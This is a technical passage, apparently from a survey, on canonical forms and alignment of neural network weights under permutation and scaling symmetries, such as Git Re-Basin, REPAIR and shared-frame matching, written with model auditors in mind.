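f(x) = 2·tanh(1 − 3x) + 4·tanh(3x − 1) + 5·tanh(2) + tanh(x)

The first two units match after a sign flip, so they merge into 2·tanh(3x − 1). The third is a constant, about 4.82, which moves to the output bias. Two units remain, and adding two blank ones keeps the file the same size. An algorithm that Rüger and Ossen published in 1997 doesn't merge or remove units. It flips the sign of each unit with a negative bias, then sorts the units by bias. Changing the first two units' outgoing weights from 2 and 4 to 3 and 5 leaves f the same but changes their algorithm's result.

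In a ReLU layer, two units are copies if the incoming weights and bias of one are a positive multiple of the other's. Fixing the scale before looking for copies is simplest, because copies then have identical incoming weights and biases. In the earlier three-unit example, merging the two copies of relu(3x + 4y) gives a single outgoing weight of 2, regardless of how the file split that weight between them. Merging copies doesn't remove larger groups of ReLU units that cancel jointly. In deeper networks, removing a unit can leave a unit in the previous layer with no outgoing connections, so the program has to recheck earlier layers.

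Near-copies are much harder to handle. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) proves that, for one-hidden-layer tanh networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether a small change to each weight could give a network that needs no more than a certain number of units. Merging all units that agree within some tolerance doesn't solve the problem, because unit A can be within tolerance of B, and B of C, when A and C are too far apart. The result then depends on which pair the program merges first.

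### Fixing the scale

One convention gives every hidden unit an incoming weight vector of length 1. In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) start at the first hidden layer, divide each unit's incoming weights and bias by the length of its incoming weight vector, and multiply its outgoing weights by the same length. One pass is enough, because rescaling a unit does not change the incoming weights of units already normalized. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) begins the proof of its uniqueness theorem with the same normalization. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) includes the bias in the length and also allows a length of 0.

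For classifiers, Pittorino and colleagues also rescale the whole last layer, since multiplying all the outputs by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest. This does change the outputs, so it isn't a symmetry in the sense used here. If a classifier uses softmax to turn outputs of 2 and 0 into probabilities, the first class gets 88%. Halving the outputs reduces that to 73%. An auditor who cares about a model's confidence should leave out this step.

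Another convention makes each unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors equally long. Suppose their lengths are u and v. Multiplying the incoming weights by s and dividing the outgoing weights by s makes the sum of squared lengths s²u² + v²/s². This is smallest when s² = v/u, which makes both lengths √(uv). In a deeper network, balancing one layer unbalances its neighbours, so Stock, Graham and colleagues cycle through the layers repeatedly in *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks* (2019). They prove that if every hidden unit has at least one nonzero incoming and one nonzero outgoing weight, the weights converge from any starting point to the unique rescaling with the smallest total sum of squares.

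The table applies both conventions to the two-unit example, f(x, y) = 2·relu(3x + 4y) + 5·relu(x).

| | 3x + 4y unit, incoming | 3x + 4y unit, outgoing | x unit, incoming | x unit, outgoing | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First file | (3, 4) | 2 | (1, 0) | 5 | 55 |
| Second file | (0.6, 0.8) | 10 | (1, 0) | 5 | 127 |
| Either file, incoming length 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 10 | (1, 0) | 5 | 127 |
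| Either file, equal lengths | (1.90, 2.53) | 3.16 | (2.24, 0) | 2.24 | 30 |

The unit-length convention is simpler and takes a single pass. In deep networks, a program can only approximate the equal-length form, so two equivalent files agree only as closely as its stopping rule requires. But equal lengths are better for measuring distances. Suppose the product of a unit's incoming and outgoing lengths is 0.0001, so that the unit contributes almost nothing to the output. Under the unit-length convention, its incoming vector is still as long as any other unit's, and noise in that vector's direction counts fully toward the distance. Under the equal-length convention, both vectors have length 0.01, and they shrink smoothly to zero as the outgoing weight does. With unit lengths, the incoming vector stays at length 1 until the outgoing weight reaches zero, then drops out abruptly.

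Many training runs include weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, which pushes the weights toward balance but may not balance them fully. In *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) trained a small image classifier with 392 parameters using weight decay, and the trained networks never reached the minimum. An auditor therefore can't assume that training has made the scaling step unnecessary.

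### Fixing signs and sorting

ReLU units have no sign-flip symmetry, but each tanh unit has two equivalent versions with opposite signs, so a canonical form needs a rule for choosing between them. Rüger and Ossen make the bias positive, while Farrugia-Roberts makes the incoming weight positive. Both rules are unstable when the value that must be positive is near zero. Suppose a unit has an incoming vector of length 1, an outgoing weight of 1 and a bias of 0.001. If the bias drops to −0.001, Rüger and Ossen's rule reverses the sign of the whole unit, which moves its weights by about 2.8. Making the incoming weight with the largest magnitude positive is more stable, because a small change can't reverse the sign of a large weight. However, a small change can still flip the unit if two incoming weights of opposite sign are almost tied for largest magnitude.

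The last step sorts the units by a key. Biases are easy to use as keys, but many networks, including the running example, don't have them. The length of each unit's incoming weight vector also works unless the scaling step has set every length to 1, in which case the program can use the length of the outgoing weight vector. Another option is lexicographic order, which compares units by their first incoming weight, then by the second if the first is tied, and so on. Farrugia-Roberts uses this kind of order for networks with one input, sorting by incoming weight and breaking ties by bias.

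Lexicographic order separates any two units that differ in their incoming weights or bias. But in a deep network, the "first" incoming weight comes from whichever unit is first in the previous layer. If a different unit comes first, the next layer's keys all change, and the disruption can spread through the rest of the network. Biases and lengths don't depend on the order of the previous layer, but lengths tend to bunch together. If each unit has 4,096 independent, normally distributed weights, as many networks do at the start of training, the lengths vary by only about 1%.

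With incoming length 1 and the largest outgoing weight first, both files of the running example have this canonical form:

| | Incoming | Outgoing |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 10 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0) | 5 |

Reordering the numbers in a file doesn't change them, but rescaling rounds them, so a computer may not reproduce this agreement to the last digit. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, dividing 1 by 49 and multiplying the result by 49 gives 0.9999999999999999, which is enough to change a hash. Rounding the canonical form to fewer digits before hashing removes most of these mismatches, but not all, because a value close to a rounding boundary may still round up in one network and down in another.

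### Why sorting replaces the search tree

Graph programs need individualization and branching because colour refinement leaves many vertices with the same colour. A trained layer seldom has this problem. In *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026) checked the biases of 60,000 small networks for exact ties. Each network stores one handwritten digit as a function from pixel position to brightness. At full precision, none had two equal biases in the same hidden layer.

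Ties appear when the biases are stored less precisely. Dayan and colleagues rounded each layer's biases to an evenly spaced grid. On a 16-bit grid, 97.98% of networks had no ties, compared with 72.66% on a 12-bit grid and 0.62% on an 8-bit grid. When they also allowed five measures of the length of the incoming weights as keys, about 80% of the 8-bit networks had at least one key with no ties.

These networks had only 32 units per hidden layer, and the number of possible ties grows with the square of the width. A layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million pairs. If its biases fell evenly across the 65,536 values of a 16-bit grid, about 128 of those pairs would tie. A wide layer stored at low precision therefore needs a key that draws on many weights, or a lexicographic comparison to break ties.

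Dayan and colleagues also construct two networks in which sorting by bias or length achieves nothing. Each has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units, and one output. All the biases are zero, and every nonzero weight is 1. The connections between the hidden layers form a single ring of eight units in one network and two rings of four in the other. No permutation turns one network into the other, yet colour refinement cannot distinguish them, just as it could not distinguish the six-cycle from the two triangles.

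But both networks compute 8·relu(x), and all the units in their first hidden layers are copies of one another. Merging the copies reduces both networks to one unit per layer and removes the difficulty. The same approach works for any feedforward network without skip connections. Once the program has merged the copies, no two units in the first hidden layer have the same incoming weights and bias, so lexicographic order has no ties. Sorting that layer fixes the order of the next layer's incoming weights, so the program can merge and sort each later layer in turn until it reaches the output. It has to solve the graph problem only if an auditor chooses to keep the copies.

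### Near-ties

Exact ties are rare, but near-ties are common. For example, if the units of the network relu(x + 0.500) + relu(y + 0.501) are sorted by bias, the canonical form lists the incoming weights (1, 0) and then (0, 1). Adding 0.002 to the first bias raises it to 0.502, so the units swap places and the list becomes (0, 1) and then (1, 0). Four weights have each changed by 1, so the canonical form has moved a distance of about 2, even though the output has changed by at most 0.002 for any input.

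To see how often this could happen, suppose 4,096 keys fall independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Neighbouring keys are 0.00024 apart on average, and the chance that a particular gap is smaller than ε is about 1 − e^(−4096ε). About 17 of the 4,095 neighbouring pairs are therefore within 0.000001 of each other, and about a third are within 0.0001. Real keys cluster, which produces even more close pairs when the keys span the same range.

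The resulting jumps can be large. Suppose each unit's incoming vector has length 1 and the vectors are nearly perpendicular, as random vectors with many entries are. Swapping 17 separate pairs then moves the layer's incoming weights by about 8, compared with a total length of 64. Editing a single unit can cause a larger jump. If the edit changes the unit's key from the lowest in the layer to the highest, every other unit shifts by one place, and the canonical form moves by about 91, the same as the distance between two unrelated layers.

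Sorting can put similar units in different positions, which matters when interpreting distances between canonical forms. Gamst and Walker (2017), in *The energy landscape of a simple neural network*, trained 320,000 networks, each with five hidden layers of five ReLU units, on the same function. They rescaled each network to minimize its sum of squares and sorted the units by length. Almost all the networks had learned a similar smooth approximation of the function, but in a sample of a million pairs for each of two training methods, the closest pairs were about 4 apart. This is good evidence that the sample contained no exact duplicates. It is weaker evidence about how different the networks were, because the best reordering of units could bring a pair closer together than sorting does, and would never leave them further apart.

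### Why no sorting rule removes the jumps

A better key can make these jumps rarer, but no key can eliminate them. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that no rule for putting a list of vectors into a canonical order is continuous everywhere if there are at least two vectors with at least two entries each. This applies to hidden units because each one is a vector made up of its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights.

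When units have two incoming weights each, no rule for ordering them can be continuous. Suppose a continuous rule lists a unit with incoming weights (1, 0) before one with (−1, 0), and both vectors rotate together through half a turn. They never coincide, so the rule must keep listing the same moving vector first. After the half turn, the vectors have swapped places, so the rule lists (−1, 0) first. But the network contains the same two units as at the start, so the rule should still list (1, 0) first.

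Sorting single numbers avoids this problem because two numbers that change continuously can't swap order without first becoming equal, and swapping equal numbers doesn't change the list. If an edit changes one bias from 0.500 to 0.502 while another stays at 0.501, the sorted list changes from (0.500, 0.501) to (0.501, 0.502), and each entry moves by only 0.001. A sorted list of keys is therefore a stable invariant, although it leaves out most of the network. The jump occurs when the program uses the keys to order whole units, because two units with equal keys can have very different weights.

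The theorem is compatible with Dayan and colleagues' proof that sorting by bias or by length is continuous wherever the keys in each layer are distinct. In the rotation, the two units' keys must change order at some point, and at that point they are equal. The theorem shows that jumps must exist, but not how often trained networks come close to one.

Dym and colleagues propose replacing the single ordering with several weighted ones, which they call a weighted frame. Each ordering comes from sorting the vectors along a fixed direction. Its weight is proportional to the smallest gap between the vectors along that direction, so an ordering that is about to change has almost no weight. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1 apart along the direction (1, 0) but tie along (1, 1), so the second ordering has weight 0. If the first vector becomes (1.002, 0), the gaps become 1.002 and 0.002,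 and the second ordering's weight rises to only 0.2%. For n distinct vectors with d entries each, the smallest number of suitable directions that guarantees at least one without ties is n(d − 1).

Dym and colleagues tested weighted frames on handwritten digits converted to sets of 100 points, which a neural network had to classify regardless of the order of the points. Accuracy was 25.5% with unsorted points and 85.6% with points sorted from left to right. A weighted frame that averaged the classifier's output over randomly drawn orderings achieved 75.5% with one ordering, 85.6% with five and 88.4% with 25, so continuity helped only with enough averaging.

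Weighted frames are less useful to an auditor. They are designed for averaging a function's output over many orderings, and they don't produce a single file to hash or a fixed meaning for "unit 37". They would also be very large, since a layer of 4,096 units with 4,096 numbers each would need almost 17 million directions.

### Using a reference model

Another approach is to order the units by matching them to a fixed reference model. In the near-tie example, suppose the reference is the original network, whose units have incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). After the edit, matching each unit to its original position gives a total similarity (the sum of the dot products) of 2, while swapping the units gives 0. The method therefore keeps the original order, and the canonical form moves by only 0.002. Jumps are still unavoidable, but they occur where two different matchings are equally good,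 and a lightly edited copy of the reference is usually far from such a point.

Erdogan (2025), in *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights*, uses this method to prepare ReLU networks as training data for a model that generates new weights. He aligns every network to one reference network, then rescales each hidden unit so that its incoming weight vector has length 1. Erdogan notes that this removes the scaling symmetry exactly but the permutation symmetry only approximately, because the matching algorithms for whole networks don't always find the best match. Two reordered copies of the same network could therefore end up as different files. If the matching compares raw weights, its result can also depend on each unit's arbitrary scale, so fixing the scale before aligning is safer.

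Pittorino and colleagues fix the scale first, then match the layers one at a time. For networks that differ only by a permutation, they expect this to recover the correct order almost surely. But their matching ignores biases. In a network with a single input, every unit in the first hidden layer has an incoming weight of 1 or −1 after scaling, so the matching can't distinguish relu(x) from relu(x − 1). Including the biases solves this.

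A form based on a reference model is canonical only relative to that model. To compare results, auditors need the same reference file as well as the same software. "Unit 37" then means the unit that best matches unit 37 of the reference. This numbering works well for successive versions of one model, but it is less meaningful for a network with no close counterpart to that unit.

### Learning a canonical form

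In *Symmetry-Aware Graph Metanetwork Autoencoders*, Boufalis, Carrasco-Pollo and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to produce the standard representative. An encoder compresses a network's weights into a short list of numbers that, by design, doesn't change when the units are permuted or rescaled. A decoder then turns the list into a complete set of weights. It is trained to match the original network's outputs, so it doesn't have to reproduce the original order or scale of the units.

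Boufalis and colleagues tried two encoders. ScaleGMN ignores both permutation and scaling, which for sine and tanh activations means sign flips, while Neural Graphs ignores only permutation. The first test used small sine-activation networks that each store a handwritten digit. On networks held out from training, the mean squared error between the original and reconstructed pixels was 0.0106 with ScaleGMN and 0.0135 with Neural Graphs. ScaleGMN also gave rescaled copies of one network the same code, while Neural Graphs gave them different codes.

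The second test used small image classifiers with three layers of 16 channels. For ReLU classifiers, the reconstructed network's accuracy differed from the original's by an average of 1.1 percentage points with ScaleGMN and 1.4 with Neural Graphs. For tanh classifiers, the differences were 0.9 and 1.1 points.

Boufalis and colleagues also measured performance at points along a straight line between the weights of two networks. With the digit networks, they first used reordered or rescaled copies of the same network with a little noise added. Both the autoencoders and Git Re-Basin, a method that aligns networks by solving assignment problems, removed most of the rise in error between the copies. They then tested 20 pairs of different classifiers. Accuracy still fell sharply at the midpoint after alignment with Git Re-Basin. When they used the autoencoder's reconstructions instead, accuracy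 changed almost steadily from one network's level to the other's. The two encoders performed about equally well.

The classifier result is weaker evidence about the original networks than it appears, because the autoencoder connects two approximations from the same decoder. Git Re-Basin connects the original networks, changing only the order of their neurons. Some of the smoothness in the autoencoder's result may come from the decoder, which could produce similar weights for any classifier of this kind.

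Strictly speaking, the decoder's output isn't a canonical form, because it doesn't compute exactly the same function as the input network. Because the decoder doesn't have to return a member of the equivalence class, it can avoid the jumps that Dym and colleagues proved are inevitable for rules that do. But the inexact output is a serious drawback for an auditor. An average error of one percentage point in accuracy is large enough to hide a backdoor that affects only a few inputs, and the decoder might leave the backdoor out of its reconstruction.

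The method also needs a large collection of similar networks for training. Once trained, it processes a new network in time proportional to the number of weights, without solving assignment problems. Boufalis and colleagues tested it only on small networks and left transformers to future work. A learned code could help an auditor search a large collection for similar models, but checking whether two files encode the same network still requires the exact procedure.

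## Aligning one network to another

Numbering a network's units by a reference model requires knowing which units in the two networks correspond. Researchers developed most alignment methods in order to merge models by averaging their weights into one working network, so they usually judge an alignment by how well the merged network performs. Auditors mainly want to know whether the paired units correspond, and good performance after merging is only partial evidence that they do.

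### Pairing the units of one layer

Suppose networks A and B each have a layer of three units, and we have scored how similar each unit in A's layer is to each unit in B's.

| | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 | B, unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, unit 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A, unit 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A, unit 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

A greedy method takes the highest score first, so it pairs the two units numbered 1 (0.9), then the two numbered 3 (0.7). This leaves the two numbered 2, which score only 0.2, for a total of 1.8. Pairing A's unit 1 with B's unit 2, and A's unit 2 with B's unit 1, gives 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.3. This is the best total, as the four remaining pairings give 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4. The greedy method fails because it pairs A's unit 1 with the only good partner for A's unit 2, even though A's unit 1 has another good partner.

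Finding the pairing with the highest total is an assignment problem. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, solves it exactly in polynomial time, whereas trying every pairing is infeasible for a layer of thousands of units.

### Similarity from activations or from weights

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) compares several ways of aligning whole networks. One of them, activation matching, runs both networks on the same inputs and records every unit's output. The similarity of two units is the sum, over all inputs, of the product of their outputs. A 2015 version uses the correlation between the outputs instead, which has the advantage of not changing when a ReLU unit is rescaled.

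Activation matching is easy to compute because reordering one layer doesn't change what the units in other layers output, so each layer is a separate assignment problem. However, the result depends on the inputs used for matching. Two units that are inactive on all of these inputs look identical, even if one of them responds to a backdoor trigger that the inputs don't contain.

Weight matching needs no inputs. Take two networks with two hidden layers each, and let A₁, A₂, A₃ and B₁, B₂, B₃ be their weight matrices, from the input to the output. The permutation P₁ reorders the first hidden layer of B, and P₂ reorders the second. Weight matching looks for the P₁ and P₂ that maximize

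⟨A₁, P₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₂, P₂B₂P₁ᵀ⟩ + ⟨A₃, B₃P₂ᵀ⟩

where the angle brackets mean multiplying corresponding entries of two matrices and adding up the products. P₁ appears twice because reordering a layer moves both its incoming and its outgoing weights. Reordering doesn't change the overall length of B's weight vector, so maximizing this sum is the same as minimizing the straight-line distance between the two files.

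Ainsworth and colleagues' third method uses a training loop to search for the permutation that gives the averaged network the lowest loss. It produced the best merged networks, but the other two methods did nearly as well with far less computation.

### Solving one layer at a time

If P₂ is fixed, the sum splits into separate contributions from each pair of units in the first hidden layer. A pair's contribution is the dot product of the two units' incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights. Finding the best P₁ is then an ordinary assignment problem, and so is finding the best P₂ when P₁ is fixed.

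The middle term contains both permutations, so the value of pairing two units in one layer depends on how the next layer is paired. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best permutations for all layers together is NP-hard with two or more hidden layers. With one hidden layer, there is only one permutation to find, and solving a single assignment problem finds it exactly.

Git Re-Basin's weight matching therefore uses coordinate descent. It starts with B's units in their original order, visits the hidden layers in random order, and solves each layer's assignment problem with the other layers held fixed. It repeats this until nothing changes. This always ends because every change raises the total and there are only finitely many orderings, but the final ordering may not have the highest possible total.

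The following function shows how:

f(x, y) = relu(x + 0.1y) + 0.1·relu(x − 0.1y)

Suppose network A has two hidden layers of two units each. The first layer computes relu(x + 0.1y) and relu(x − 0.1y), the second multiplies the first of these by 1 and the other by 0.1, and the output adds the results. Network B is identical except that the units in each hidden layer are listed in the opposite order.

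| Change to B's order | Total similarity |
|---|---|
| None | 4.18 |
| Swap the first hidden layer | 4.02 |
| Swap the second hidden layer | 3.98 |
| Swap both | 5.03 |

Swapping both layers would turn B back into A, but swapping either one alone lowers the total. Coordinate descent therefore stops where it started and doesn't find the alignment that would show the two files are copies.

Trained networks seem to be easier to align than this example. In a handful of experiments, Ainsworth and colleagues relabelled a network's units with a known permutation, and the algorithm recovered it exactly after three or four passes over the layers. Canonical forms are still the safer test of whether two files are equivalent.

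For networks that are not copies, the random order of the visits also matters. In *$C^2M^3$*, Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024) aligned three pairs of networks, using nine random seeds for each pair. Within each pair, the merged network's test accuracy varied by 6 to 7 percentage points across seeds. Anyone who reports an alignment should therefore record the seed.

### The single-basin conjecture

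The loss usually rises along a straight line from one network's weights to another's. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds a linear interpolation between the losses at its two ends. Two networks from separate training runs normally have a high barrier between them, even if both perform well.

In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that loss barriers between trained networks arise because the networks' units are ordered differently. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) state the conjecture formally in *REPAIR*. Roughly, if networks are wide enough, nearly all the solutions found by ordinary training can be reordered so that almost no barrier remains between them. The loss landscape would then have essentially one basin, repeated in a huge number of reordered copies. The name "re-basin" refers to permuting one network to move it into another's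 basin.

The original evidence was thin. According to Ainsworth and colleagues, Entezari's group demonstrated a low barrier only for networks with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST, and the search took days. Entezari's group also found that barriers between separately trained networks were statistically similar to barriers between reordered copies of a single network. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that this would also be true if training produced many kinds of solution that differ by more than reordering, with barriers between all of them.

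### What the Git Re-Basin experiments found

Ainsworth and colleagues tested the conjecture by aligning pairs of separately trained networks and measuring the barrier between them. For networks with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained on MNIST, all three of their methods removed the barrier, and one of these, weight matching, took about three seconds.

They then tested two kinds of convolutional network, VGG-16 and ResNet20 (which has skip connections), on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At ordinary width, a barrier remained after alignment. It shrank as they widened the networks and disappeared for the widest ResNets, which nobody had shown before for separately trained networks of this kind.

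Crisostomi and colleagues later repeated this comparison. The table gives their average loss barriers on CIFAR-10 test images, where "2×" means twice the standard width.

| Network | Without alignment | After Git Re-Basin |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, 2× | 5.45 | 0.86 |
| ResNet20, 4× | 3.26 | 0.80 |
| ResNet20, 8× | 2.40 | 0.13 |
| ResNet20, 16× | 2.12 | 0.07 |
| VGG-16 | 2.31 | 0.24 |

A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of about 2.30, so the unaligned averages are about as bad as guessing or worse. The average of two aligned 16× networks, however, works almost as well as the original networks.

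Results were weaker on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Weight matching reduced the barrier between two ResNet50 networks by 67%, and the merged network classified 51% of images correctly. Repeated passes over the layers were essential, since a single pass gave only about 7%.

Ainsworth and colleagues list several cases where their methods fail, including narrow networks, networks early in training, VGG networks trained on MNIST, and some networks trained with unsuitable learning rates. A failure doesn't refute the conjecture, because the search may have missed a good permutation. It is just as possible that narrow networks differ in ways no permutation can fix.

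They also constructed a counterexample by hand, in which the task is to recognize points with negative x and positive y in a square where both coordinates run from −1 to 1. Two networks, each with two hidden layers of two ReLU units, solve it perfectly. One applies the effective ReLU to y in the first layer and to x in the second, and the other does the reverse. None of the four ways to reorder the second network's units gives a path without a barrier. For instance, with the units in their original order, the weights entering each hidden layer average to zero, so the merged network gives the same answer for every point.

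Both networks compute −relu(x) − relu(−y) everywhere in the square. They differ only outside it, so they aren't strictly equivalent. Neither alignment nor a canonical form based on permutation and scaling would show how closely they agree. The conjecture concerns only networks that training is likely to produce, so the counterexample doesn't contradict it, but it does show that this restriction is necessary.

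*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) provides some theoretical support in a simpler case, linear networks, which have no activation function. It proves that for one family of these networks, reordering units can connect minima that are otherwise disconnected. But the connecting paths may be curved, so this property is weaker than the one conjectured.

### Repairing the averaged network

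Jordan and colleagues found that much of the remaining barrier came from a loss of variance in the merged network's units rather than from poor matching. Aligned units in two separately trained networks typically have a correlation of only about 0.4. If both units have the same variance, their average has (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7 times that variance. This calculation is exact only for the first layer, but the losses tend to accumulate. If every layer kept 70% of the variance, about 3% would remain after ten layers. In a merged network with 35 layers, they found that the last units barely responded to the input.

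REPAIR rescales and shifts each unit in the merged network so that the mean and standard deviation of its output match the average of the two originals. For a pair of ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, this raised the merged network's accuracy from 66.0% to 94.1%, close to the originals' 95.5%. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, accuracy rose from under 1% to 56.5%, which still left a barrier of about 20 percentage points.

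This also explained why Git Re-Basin had succeeded with ResNets when earlier work hadn't. Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced the usual batch normalization with layer normalization. Batch normalization uses fixed statistics once training ends, while layer normalization recomputes them for each input, which partly undoes the shrinkage. In Jordan and colleagues' tests on 8× ResNet20 networks, merging without repair gave 90.3% accuracy with layer normalization but only 32.3% with batch normalization. Repair raised these to 93.2% and 94.4%, respectively.

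REPAIR changes the merged network but not the alignment. A low barrier after REPAIR is therefore weaker evidence that two networks match than a low barrier without it. The correlation of 0.4 is probably more useful to an auditor, because it suggests that "unit 37" in one training run and the unit matched to it in another are often only loosely similar in function, even when the merged network performs well.

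### Leaving some units unmatched

Solving an assignment problem gives every unit a partner, even units with no real counterpart, which is a particular problem for networks trained on different data. *PLeaS* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with partial matching. It first aligns the two networks by their activations, then merges only the most similar pairs in each layer and keeps both units of every other pair. Merging k pairs in a layer of d units leaves 2d − k units. In the three-unit example, merging the two pairs with similarity 0.8 and keeping the 0.7 pair separate would give four units.

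PLeaS then recalculates the merged network's weights one layer at a time. It uses least squares to make each layer reproduce the averaged activations of the two aligned networks as closely as possible.

Nasery and colleagues merged pairs of ResNet50 networks that had different starting points and had been fine-tuned on different styles of image, such as clip art and paintings. The merged networks averaged 38.6% accuracy with PLeaS and 17.8% with Git Re-Basin, compared with 57.4% from running both original networks and combining their outputs. Each merged network was the same size as one original, so PLeaS had merged every pair of matched units, and its improvement over Git Re-Basin came from the least-squares step.

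Partial matching helps when the merged network can be made larger. For networks fine-tuned from the same starting point, making the merged network 20% larger raised accuracy on clip art from 59.6% to 64.2%, almost matching the 64.4% from running both original networks.

An auditor could use the same idea to look for units without a counterpart. But the number of pairs PLeaS merges depends on how large the user wants the merged network to be. It has no threshold for when two units are too different to correspond, so an auditor would have to supply one.

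### How alignment differs from canonical labelling

Both methods put a network's units in a particular order, but they use different information to choose it.

| | Alignment | Canonical labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Two networks | One network |
| What determines the order | Similarity to the reference model | A fixed rule |
| Comparing 1,000 files with one another | 499,500 alignments | 1,000 canonical forms |
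| A small change to the weights | Usually leaves the pairing alone | Can reorder units with nearly tied keys |
| A reordered copy | Usually recovers the order, with no guarantee in deep networks | Gives the same form, apart from ties and rounding |
| Two unrelated networks | Returns a pairing anyway | Gives two different forms |

The three-unit example shows why alignment tolerates noise. The best pairing has a total of 2.3, and the next best has 1.8. The two pairings differ in four of the similarity scores, so the best stays best as long as no score changes by more than 0.125. Sorting a wide layer by a single key often leaves a far smaller margin. Alignment can also use all of a unit's weights, so editing one seldom matters much.

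Alignment finds the best pairing of units available, however poor it is. Suppose two unrelated layers each have 4,096 units, with 4,096 random incoming weights per unit. The average cosine similarity between units is zero, but a typical unit's most similar counterpart scores about 0.06 because there are so many candidates. In smaller layers, chance similarities can be much larger. A positive score after alignment is therefore not evidence that two networks are related until an auditor compares it with scores for networks known to be unrelated. This comparison is especially important when testing whether two language models share ancestry.

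If units can flip sign, an alignment program has to choose signs as well as partners.

### When three pairings disagree

Alignments between pairs of networks may also contradict one another. Take three networks with two ReLU units each. Every incoming weight vector has length 1, every outgoing weight is 1, and the vectors point in these directions:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0° | 180° |
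| Network B | 60° | 240° |
| Network C | 120° | 300° |

The best alignment of A with B pairs units that have the same number, since they are 60° apart and the alternatives are 120° apart. The same holds for B and C. But C's unit 1, at 120°, is closer to A's unit 2 than to A's unit 1, so following the pairings from A to B to C and back to A takes A's unit 1 to A's unit 2. Each pairing is already optimal, so a better search wouldn't remove the inconsistency.

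Canonical forms can't disagree in this way, because unit 1 in one network always corresponds to unit 1 in another. This guarantees only that the labels are consistent, and two units with the same number may still have nothing in common.

Crisostomi and colleagues measured the effect by using Git Re-Basin to map a trained network around a loop of three networks. Its weights ended up a distance of about 41 from where they started, in a different basin. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, adds that even with two networks, the permutation from A to B need not be the inverse of the one from B to A. This two-network inconsistency arises because the search is approximate. An exact solution would match the same units in both directions, barring ties.

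### Matching many models through a shared frame

Crisostomi and colleagues solve this by giving each network one permutation, which maps it into a shared frame they call the universe. To map network B to network A, we apply B's permutation and then the inverse of A's. The permutations cancel around any loop, so a network mapped through others and back returns unchanged. The method chooses the permutations that maximize the total similarity between all pairs of networks in the shared frame.

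Requiring consistent alignments can make some pairs match less well. In the example with three networks, each pair's best alignment has a total cosine similarity of 1 between incoming weights, so the three pairs total 3. A shared frame can achieve the best alignment for only two pairs. The third contributes −1, which reduces the total to 1.

The method searches for the permutations with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which updates all layers together. The algorithm temporarily allows fractional pairings, in which a unit can be half matched to each of two others. At each step it works out which changes would raise the total fastest, solves one assignment problem per layer to find a target, and moves part of the way towards it. The search involves no random choices, so repeated runs on the same files give the same answer, although it may not be the best one.

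The loop error fell from about 41 to zero, as the design guarantees. Results are mixed on whether the alignments are also better. Crisostomi and colleagues merged five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and compared the result with MergeMany, an extension of Git Re-Basin that repeatedly aligns each network to the average of the others. Test accuracy was 40% with the shared frame and 37% with MergeMany. Repair raised these to 69% and 50%, so most of the shared frame's advantage appeared only after repair.

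When Crisostomi and colleagues aligned five ResNets to one of the five, the merged network's accuracy depended heavily on which one they chose, falling as low as 65%. Aligning all five to a shared frame worked about as well as choosing the best reference network.

It did badly on three public ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. Even after repair, the merged network reached only 7% accuracy, compared with 30% for MergeMany. Crisostomi and colleagues suggest that one hard-to-match pair worsened the merge of all three, since a consistent solution has to work for every pair. They also advise against assuming that permutations that remove the barriers exist in general.

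Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, explain why aligning networks in pairs doesn't guarantee that they can all be aligned to a shared frame. Weak connectivity, as they define it, means that each pair of networks has a permutation that removes the barrier between them. Strong connectivity requires one permutation per network that works for all pairs at once. They argue that earlier experiments, including Git Re-Basin's, supported only weak connectivity. People often misquote Entezari and colleagues' conjecture as claiming only this weak version. In tests with three networks, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues found that barriers shrink as width grows, which suggests that strong connectivity may hold for very wide networks.

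Researchers have found that one permutation can align two training runs at every stage of training. An auditor with saved copies from two runs may therefore need only one alignment. The auditor should compute it from copies saved late in training, because weight matching relies on large weights that take time to develop.

*Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a simpler shared reference model to compare networks with one hidden layer trained from different random seeds. It describes each unit by its incoming and outgoing weights, averages these descriptions across the training runs, and matches every run to the average. It then recomputes the average and repeats the matching. The average serves as the reference model and doesn't favour any one run.

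Shared frames are the closest alignment comes to a canonical form, because each network gets a single ordering that works for every comparison. But the ordering depends on which networks are in the collection, and adding one more can renumber the units of all the others. The frame's numbering is also arbitrary, because reordering the units of every network in the same way leaves all the similarities unchanged. An auditor who wants lasting labels could compute a frame once, publish the averaged weights, and align each later model to them.

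## Extra symmetries in transformers and how to remove them

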